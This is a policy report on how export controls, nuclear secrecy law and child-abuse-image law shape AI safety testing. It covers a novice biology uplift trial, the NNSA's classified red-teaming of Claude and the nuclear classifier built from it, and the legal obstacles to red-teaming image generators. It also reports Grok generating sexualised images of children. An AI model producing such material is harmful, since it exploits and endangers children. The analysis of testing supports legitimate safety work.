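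A developer that needs a licence may wait longer than a month. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American technology companies were waiting longer for BIS decisions and learning less about the progress of their applications. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20%, reviews lasting months and a fall of about 25% in the number of licences processed. These findings concern technology exports in general and chips, so applications for biological tests may move faster or slower.

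Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the same law also gives developers a reason to test. If a released model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, its developer may be responsible for each disclosure. A developer that takes this risk seriously will want to know what the model reveals before releasing it to millions of people.

Which incentive is stronger depends on enforcement. Testing helps protect a developer if officials pursue disclosures by released models, but a developer is safer with fewer records if officials look mainly at the records of internal tests. Neither Bloomfield and colleagues nor Just Security cites a penalty of either kind, so developers have little evidence of which approach officials will take.

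### OpenAI's request for an exemption

In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI and set a deadline of 27 October. On that day Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent an 11-page reply, mostly about energy, manufacturing and federal procurement.

Lehane asked BIS and DDTC to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need authorisation. Either step would let developers test with "vetted personnel" without first going through a long licensing process.

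The request is the best public evidence that a major developer regards export law as a practical obstacle to testing. However, OpenAI named no evaluation that it had delayed, shrunk or moved, and a company lobbying for lighter rules has a reason to stress the burden. OpenAI also asked the agencies to confirm that no authorisation was necessary, which suggests that it was unsure how far the law applied. Such uncertainty can discourage testing even when the testing would be legal.

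Bloomfield and colleagues propose guidance with guaranteed response times, followed by a narrow exception for approved organisations. The government could limit the exception to testers from low-risk countries, require staff screening and inspect the records. This would take more work than the general authorisation Lehane requested, but officials would keep more control over who sees the results.

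By early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have issued guidance or an exemption for AI safety testing. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a large AI-related rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chips and remote computing power and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's summary does not mention safety tests.

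An answer does not look close. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, says the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Mondaq's commentary *More Guards, No Guides* notes that BIS's request for a larger budget covers nearly 300 new agents but does not mention the licence backlog or better guidance for businesses.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Export law applies to biological tests done entirely on a screen. Such tests cannot show whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is the largest public uplift trial of its kind.

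The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Both groups first received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and blocked email and messaging for everyone, so that nobody could ask an expert for help.

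Over eight weeks the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked on five tasks that together modelled how a specialist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence:

1. measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
2. keeping human cells alive and growing
3. assembling pieces of DNA
4. producing a harmless virus
5. measuring the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample

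The staff gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the second, third and fourth tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. The researchers also found no significant difference on any single task when they counted all participants.

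Other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also mastered cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

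Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The result makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it does not rule out that the models helped.

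The trial had too few participants for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A government that took the main result as proof of safety would be relying on a test that could easily have missed a serious effect.

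The benefit was modest partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements or what healthy cells look like. During the trial, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them.

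Computer-based tests from the same period produced more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but AI made no clear difference on long written questions in virology. The tasks involved no manual work, so a model could do most of what they required.

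The contrast matters for law because computer-based tests are much easier to run in any country. If laboratory rules or costs discourage physical trials, governments will depend more on computer-based tests, which showed the larger effect. The results of physical trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The stronger models of 2026, and volunteers with more practice using them, might do considerably better.

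### Approvals and harmless stand-ins

Advarra, a commercial ethics review company, approved the trial's protocol. An institutional biosafety committee also took part, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

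Participants took safety training and gave written consent. They worked at biosafety level 2, the second of four standard levels of laboratory protection, and handled no dangerous pathogens. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus does not cause disease.

Hong and colleagues also separated the tasks and did not have people use the product of one in the next. For the virus task, staff supplied the DNA instead of having people use what they had assembled, so nobody went from a genetic sequence to even a harmless virus in one continuous project. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

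The paper describes these choices as ways to reduce risk and does not attribute them to any law. The law probably reinforced them, since a trial with dangerous pathogens would have needed a different laboratory, government approval and background checks. But even without those requirements, it would have been unethical to give such pathogens to 153 beginners.

Export law had no visible effect on the trial either. The entry requirements included age, availability, English and limited experience, but not citizenship, and the methods section does not mention export licences. Using harmless organisms as stand-ins probably helped here too, because instructions for handling them are much less likely to be controlled information.

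### Rules on dangerous pathogens

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the United States has no single law on laboratory safety. Only the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed pathogens and toxins, carries enforceable federal penalties. Other work falls under a mix of law, guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism.

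Britain and the EU rely more on general duties to notify the authorities. British laboratories must comply with the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, workplace safety law, and rules on genetic modification. In the EU, one directive protects workers from biological agents and another covers the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms. Member states put both into national law and decide most security questions themselves.

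| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping listed dangerous pathogens | The laboratory registers with the Select Agent Program | The laboratory notifies the Home Office beforehand | Employers notify a national authority; some states, such as France, also require a security permit |
| Access for individuals | The FBI checks each person; the law excludes some groups, including most nationals of countries on the US terrorism list | Police can demand the names of people with access, and the Home Secretary can exclude individuals | Member states set their own rules |
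| Harmless genetically modified microorganisms | Federal guidelines bind institutions with certain federal research funding; some cities add their own rules | The laboratory notifies the safety regulator before first using the premises | The laboratory notifies a national authority before first using the premises |

The last row matters most for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. In Britain or the EU, the organisers would have had to notify an authority about the premises, even though the organisms were harmless. In most of the United States, a privately funded laboratory would have no equivalent federal duty. Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an exception. It has regulated this kind of genetic work since 1977 and applies the federal guidelines to private laboratories. None of these rules would have prevented the trial, but they would have changed the paperwork and perhaps the starting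 date.

American policy is also unsettled. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the federal policy on risky pathogen research within 120 days and the one on screening orders for synthetic DNA within 90 days. More than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether officials had done either. A laboratory seeking federal money for an uplift trial may therefore not know which conditions will apply.

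### The most toxic chemicals

A similar trial in chemistry would face international limits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Schedule 1 lists the agents of greatest concern. A country may make, keep or use these agents only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and its total stock may not exceed one tonne. The convention confines most production to a few approved facilities.

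The treaty lets ordinary laboratories make very small amounts of these chemicals for research or medicine without special approval, although national law can be stricter. This does not cover protective work, such as developing defences against chemical weapons. A trial of whether AI makes chemical attacks easier could plausibly count as protective work, and would then have to take place in an approved facility.

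The convention also makes such a trial hard to repeat abroad. A country may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the treaty, both governments must give advance notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Institutes therefore cannot share these materials as quickly as they share test questions. A trial with harmless substitutes avoids these restrictions but, as in biology, leaves some doubt about how well the result applies to the real chemicals.

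### Questions that no country can test, and questions that depend on the country

A lawful trial cannot ask volunteers to produce a working biological or chemical weapon and count how many succeed. The United States, Britain and every EU state belong to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The biological treaty bans making or keeping agents without a protective or other peaceful justification, and it bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. A government could not justify a complete weapon as defensive research, though it might try to justify a small amount of an agent that way.

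Testers also cannot directly test whether a beginner could handle a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Laboratories that hold these organisms must train their staff and control who gets in, so a volunteer who may lawfully handle the material is no longer an untrained outsider. Researchers have to use harmless organisms instead and assume that the skills are similar. They can test parts of that assumption with trained staff in a secure laboratory, but not with novices.

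Whether AI helps someone obtain materials depends more on the country. The Belfer Center at Harvard counts suppliers of synthetic DNA among the remaining barriers to misuse, but warns that the United States has no binding screening rules that cover all of them. In June 2026, scientists, AI companies and DNA suppliers asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Until it does, the results of a US trial of purchasing would depend partly on which suppliers the participants chose, and might not apply in a country with stricter rules.

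The tester's nationality matters most when American technology is involved. If AISI repeated the Cambridge trial in London with a 2026 model from an American developer, the British laboratory would notify the regulator and could use the same harmless organisms. To match the original design, AISI would also need the developer to agree to switch off its safety classifiers. If the model then produced controlled information, its answer would be an export to Britain, and the EAR could treat a volunteer from a country outside the Australia Group differently from a British volunteer in the same laboratory.

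## Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge under secrecy law

Export law can bar a foreign colleague from reading an AI safety test on biology. Nuclear secrecy law is stricter because it also keeps the correct answers from nearly all American testers.

### Restricted Data

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data, which is still governed by the successor act of 1954. It covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Most other American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but lawyers often call nuclear weapons information "born secret" because its subject makes it Restricted Data as soon as someone produces it, whoever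 that person works for.

The detailed rules are less absolute. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides. The director must consider whether release would help terrorists or hostile states and whether experts already know the information, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must publish a notice of the decision. These rules weren't written for chatbots, but a model's answer to a private tester would probably count as privately produced.

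Restricted Data does not automatically lose that status when it leaks onto the internet, whereas export controls exempt much of what is already public. Officials can also classify a combination of facts that are each unclassified. A model trained only on public sources could therefore produce a classified answer.

### Who may mark the answers

To score a model's answers, testers need to know the correct ones. With narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code bars access to Restricted Data until the government has investigated a person's background and decided that access would not endanger national security. Both officials and contractors' employees can get this clearance, so a private company can do this testing under an arrangement with the government. An AI evaluator without cleared staff cannot lawfully hold the Restricted Data needed to score the answers.

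The evaluator could write its own answer key from public sources, but it would not know whether the key was correct. Experts who know cannot tell it, because the Energy Department's rules forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in open literature. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* also makes it an offence for current and former officials and contractors to knowingly pass such data to anyone not authorised to receive it. A weapons designer who marked a private company's transcripts would risk committing this offence.

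An uncleared tester who reports a model's dangerous answer to its developer would not normally violate the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*. For people outside government work, the statute applies only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe the data will be used that way. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for those who act with intent and ten years for those who only have reason to believe.

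The rules could still slow the test down. Anyone who wants to publish a transcript that may contain Restricted Data must first submit it for official review. Even when a government classifier asks about a new kind of information, the Office of Classification can take up to 90 days to decide.

### Nuclear tests without secret information

The rules presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are Restricted Data. They generally presume the opposite about basic physics, civilian reactor technology other than uranium enrichment, and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced. Testers without security clearances can therefore ask a model about a good deal of nuclear science.

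Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested models on nuclear science with 100 questions written by experts (*NuclearQA*, 2023). Even the best models of the time performed poorly. A high score on such a test would show that a model understands nuclear science, but not that it could design a weapon.

Companies also pay private evaluators to test their models for nuclear knowledge. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that Nemesys Insights tested Amazon's models for radiological and nuclear capabilities. An evaluator can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and how well it explains public material using only unclassified information, but needs classified knowledge to confirm that a weapon design would work.

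Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes workshops that the industry body held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts who took part found it difficult to assess nuclear risk without highly classified information, so they suggested concentrating instead on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. This is documentary evidence that secrecy affected the proposed scope of testing.

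The Forum also gives a reason unrelated to the law: an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining the material, not learning how to use it. If that is right, tests of weapon design knowledge matter less than their secrecy suggests. Testing a model's ability to plan an attack on a nuclear facility also involves secrets, because American law restricts the disclosure of facilities' detailed security plans. A tester who has not seen those plans cannot easily tell whether the model's attack would succeed. In January 2026 the Forum listed shared evaluations without sensitive or classified information as possible future work.

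### How the NNSA tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, already has the staff and classified information needed for such a test. According to *AI*, the department's overview of its work, the NNSA leads the government's nuclear safety testing of frontier models.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic gave the NNSA access to the model, so the NNSA did not have to share its secrets with the company. Anthropic says that these risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear weapons information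 is so sensitive. Secrecy therefore influenced where the test happened and who ran it.

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They did so without giving Anthropic the classified information behind it:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
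2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300 and explains that artificial prompts protected users' privacy.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
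5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The NNSA could thus tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without explaining the weapons science behind the correction.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's account does not include the NNSA's findings about the model's knowledge.

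The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless.

Eighty prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with none in 80, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Most real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

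The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude conversations. It flagged some discussions of Middle East news, which a second tool identified as harmless after summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful check, although their prompts were deliberately worrying.

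Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, called the project "security theater". She argues that a model depends on its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never saw nuclear secrets.

The rule on combined facts is a partial answer, since a model might assemble something secret from public pieces. A filter might also stop a model from explaining public information that a beginner would struggle to understand. But neither point is evidence that Claude could give significant help with a weapon. The NNSA's red-teaming could have settled this, but its findings are not public.

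### Later agreements for classified testing

CAISI's May 2026 agreements made classified testing available to more developers, and NIST reports that CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Evaluators from across the government can take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists. This could bring nuclear experts into CAISI's work, but NIST's announcement does not mention nuclear tests. CAISI staff would still need the proper clearance to see Restricted Data.

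The national laboratories can also run commercial models on classified computers. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The laboratory uses the models for national security research, and the NNSA did not describe this as a safety test in its announcement. The same setup would work for safety testing, because scientists could compare the models' answers with secret data without sending anything to the developer.

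Less is known about the voluntary testing programme that followed the executive order of 2 June 2026. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The order's classified process concerns cyber capabilities, so counting this programme as nuclear testing would be a guess.

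### Whether Britain can take part

The United States may share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation. Another part of the U.S. Code applies the same condition to data about the military use of nuclear weapons that officials have moved into a less restrictive secret category. A foreign tester would therefore need more than approval from Anthropic or CAISI to see the NNSA's answer key.

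Britain has had such an agreement since 1958. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive the United States has with any country. The agreement lets the two governments exchange classified information for work on atomic weapons, nuclear threat reduction and naval nuclear propulsion.

The United States and the United Kingdom signed an amendment to their Mutual Defense Agreement on 25 July 2024. According to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), the main change was removing the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment. The president's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-156*, says that this made the whole agreement indefinite and that the amendment also clarifies the provision on exchanging atomic information and related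 classified information.

A test of whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon could reasonably count as nuclear threat reduction, so the agreement may already permit British experts to help with such a test or read its results. This is only an inference from the agreement's broad terms. The official summaries do not mention AI, and there is no public evidence that British experts took part in the NNSA's tests of Claude.

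The agreement would not automatically give AISI access either. British nuclear weapons scientists are more likely to have the necessary authorisation than AISI's AI specialists, so the two groups might have to work together. Britain could also ask its own weapons scientists to mark a model's answers, if the developer supplied the model.

AISI has had a more direct role in red-teaming Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI direct access to its classifiers' scores and was in daily contact with them during critical phases.

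### Whether outsiders can trust a secret result

Scientists normally check a surprising result by repeating the experiment. Outsiders cannot repeat a classified test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge because they cannot see the questions, the model's answers or the answer key. They have to trust the agency and the developer, which both have an interest in presenting their partnership as a success. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The warning is about AI in general, and classified tests are an especially difficult case.

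One possible solution is to publish a pass or fail result with a description of the method. The Energy Department's rules already recommend putting secret material in a classified addendum when it is important to tell the public as much as possible. The public part of a report could state the model version, whether its safeguards were on, how many hours experts spent testing it, and what kind of user they had in mind. These details would not normally reveal how to build a weapon.

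Readers can see from Anthropic's figures for its classifier how little evidence there was on false alarms, so even a short description helps. But they cannot tell whether the harmful prompts were hard to recognise or whether the NNSA labelled them correctly.

The NNSA would find it harder to publish a failed test than a passed one, because announcing that a model had given accurate weapons information would show people where to get it. If the model ran only on its developer's servers, the agency could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the problem. An open-weight model already on thousands of computers may be impossible to fix, so the agency would have good reason to say nothing. But if it normally announced passes, its silence might reveal the failure.

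A published verdict could be more credible if a second team with security clearances tested the same model. Another national laboratory, or British experts working under the 1958 agreement, could run the test without seeing the first team's result, and the two governments could publish whether the teams agreed. Outsiders would still depend on people with clearances, but they would no longer have to rely on a single agency's judgement.

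A passing result with a description of the test method would show that qualified people had tested a particular model, and a friendly government might accept it as a reason not to repeat the work. It would be less useful for comparing two models or deciding how strict a filter should be, because a government would need to know how much help each model gave, and that may be classified.

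## Testing image generators for child abuse material in Britain and the United States

Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may commit a crime if a safeguard fails and the test produces an image. British and American law both ban AI-generated CSAM, and in 2025 neither had a general exception for companies testing their own models. The tester can at least see at once that the safeguard has failed, whereas secrecy law can stop someone testing a model on nuclear weapons from learning whether its answer is right.

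### Why a direct test can be a crime

If a developer red-teams its image generator and gets it to produce child abuse material, the developer has an illegal image on its own computer. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, British law covers such images whether they show a real child, use a real child's likeness or depict a child who does not exist. It is a crime to make or possess one.

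In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing for child abuse material or exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, they could not tell when a safeguard failed or whether a fix had worked. He cites no prosecution of a good-faith tester, but few companies would want to risk one.

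### What developers test instead

Developers can test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict naked adults, without creating an illegal image. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, reasons that a model with both abilities can combine them. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes this approach and the doubts about it.

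The method gives a warning but does not show much of what a developer needs to know, including whether the finished product would block a request for the combination, how hard a determined user would have to try, and whether a recent fix made any difference.

Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and colleagues removed about 94% of the images of one concept, such as children, from a model's training data. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary, and the team used this harmless combination as a stand-in for child abuse material. They suggest that developers who clean their training data still need to test directly whether a model can produce the illegal material.

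Mithani reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group with US federal authorisation to handle child abuse material. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can lawfully store and review abuse images. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said it would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

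Large developers disclose little about how they test for child abuse material. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to safety principles from Thorn that include red-teaming for AI-generated abuse material. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely these tests match what an offender would try.

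### The British testing defence

On 12 November 2025, the government proposed broadening the Crime and Policing Bill's power to authorise tests for child abuse material. The new version also covers advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent, and it applies throughout the United Kingdom.

Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. Section 112 lists the offences separately for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, because a defence under English law would not protect a tester in Scotland.

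The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers fees to recover the government's costs. They can also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Hanson told the House of Lords that the regulations would need Parliament's approval and that testers would work under "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

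The Act does not specify those safeguards. AISI is to work them out with the Home Office after consulting industry, child safety organisations, police and academics. AISI wants them to stop sensitive content from leaking, set clear limits on each test and protect researchers' wellbeing.

The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says possible testers include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". Section 111 does not require a tester to be British, though the regulations could.

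The defence can cover a developer testing whether its ordinary image generator can produce illegal material, or an investigator examining a suspicious model to find out whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The second kind of work matters more because the same Act makes it a crime to possess a generator made for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says ministers could permit relevant organisations to possess such generators for testing. It mentions existing defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none for AISI.

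In *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a Scottish Parliament committee asked the UK and Scottish governments about the testing power. The committee generally holds that the Scottish Parliament should be able to scrutinise powers over matters it normally controls. The final Act requires the Secretary of State to consult Scottish ministers on such matters, but not to get their consent.

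### Whether testers can use the defence yet

The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Sections 111 and 112 took effect on 29 June, giving ministers the power to write regulations, but a developer has the new defence only once regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised it to test.

It is unclear whether ministers have made those regulations, or whether anyone has run a test under them.

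### American law and the proposals for a safe harbour

American developers have no equivalent federal scheme to wait for. Federal law generally bans AI-generated child abuse images, and Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether models can produce them. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but testers there can still face federal charges.

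Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated abuse material. It found that legal risk was hindering red-teaming at mainstream AI companies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to stop accept no such limits.

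Pfefferkorn's preferred remedy is a safe harbour, a narrow law that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for child abuse material. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter that promises not to prosecute such tests. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw such a letter, or an executive order to the same effect. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts these would work for a whole industry.

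Any safe harbour creates a risk that offenders will pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting protection to a particular company's employees and contractors. This would be quicker than the British approach, in which the government authorises testers in advance, but it would rely on companies to choose their staff carefully. It could also leave out independent researchers who want to test a model without the developer's agreement.

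Pfefferkorn has also heard the objection in Congress that a safe harbour would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. She recommends a short bill modelled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to keep their reports of abuse material for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent. Mithani does not name a bill that would create the safe harbour.

The proposal became more urgent in late December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of children at users' request and posted them on the social network X. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications Of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* quotes an apology from the Grok account for an image of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. A user had prompted the apology, so it is poor evidence of what xAI thought or did.

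Pfefferkorn responded in the New York Times in January 2026, arguing that American law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the passage, and Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* reports that she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour. The Grok case shows that a mainstream product can fail badly, but it does not show that the law was to blame, because xAI could have neglected tests that were legal.

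### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

On the day of the British announcement, the IWF (2025) published figures showing that its reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Images of children aged two or under rose from five to 92, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

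Later figures were worse, especially for video. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF placed 65% of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. In the first half of 2026, the IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images than in all of 2025.

The IWF's counts are strong evidence that the problem is growing, although they depend on where the IWF looks and what people report to it. They are weaker evidence of how much testing would help. A developer's test can reduce abuse only if offenders use that developer's model and the developer acts on the result. Mithani reports that many of the images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse, and the people who run those models are unlikely to apply for an authorisation.

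### Objections to authorised testing

A successful attack in an authorised test produces a new abuse image. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue that this material does harm as soon as it is created, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when shared. Their paper is about labelling AI content, not the British scheme, but the point also applies to tests. If a model was trained on photographs of real abuse, an image it generates may exploit the children in those photographs even if the image is never shared.

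A government can reasonably accept some of that harm to prevent more of it, because a flaw missed before release might let the public make thousands of images. The argument is weaker when testers already know that a model is unsafe and would only be adding examples. Regulations could therefore cap the number of images testers make, require prompt deletion, and allow direct tests only where indirect ones cannot answer the question.

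The British scheme is also voluntary. A campaigner quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* wanted a "mandatory duty" on developers to use the new provision. When asked about compulsory testing in a parliamentary question in January 2026, Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

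Compulsory testing would affect careless companies but not anonymous offenders. AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models, which offenders can modify after the developer has tested them. AISI and Thorn have therefore published a safety protocol that also covers the platforms that host and distribute models.

The testing defence could still help with some of these models. An authorised charity could download and test an open-weight model, and could lawfully examine a generator built for abuse if the charity's authorisation covered that. The findings might persuade a hosting platform to remove the model, but this would not remove the copies people already have.

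### Whether the defence has drawn testing to Britain

Neither AISI's account of the scheme nor the government's factsheet names a company that has moved tests to Britain or plans to. A company would gain nothing by moving its tests until authorisations are available.

Even then, an American developer could not simply give a British tester a login to a model running in the United States. The illegal image would first exist on an American server, and a defence under British law does not apply to a federal charge. The developer would probably have to send a copy of the weights to Britain, then run the model and keep the images there.

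The European Union offers no obvious alternative location for this testing. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that Germany punishes people who generate, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, and that a 2011 EU directive heavily influences German law in this area. A British authorisation would not protect a tester in Berlin either.

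A developer might avoid some of these difficulties by hiring an authorised British organisation to do the whole test. The organisation could report how often the safeguards failed and under what conditions, without sending any images to the United States. The developer could use that report to repair the model, then send the new version back for another test.

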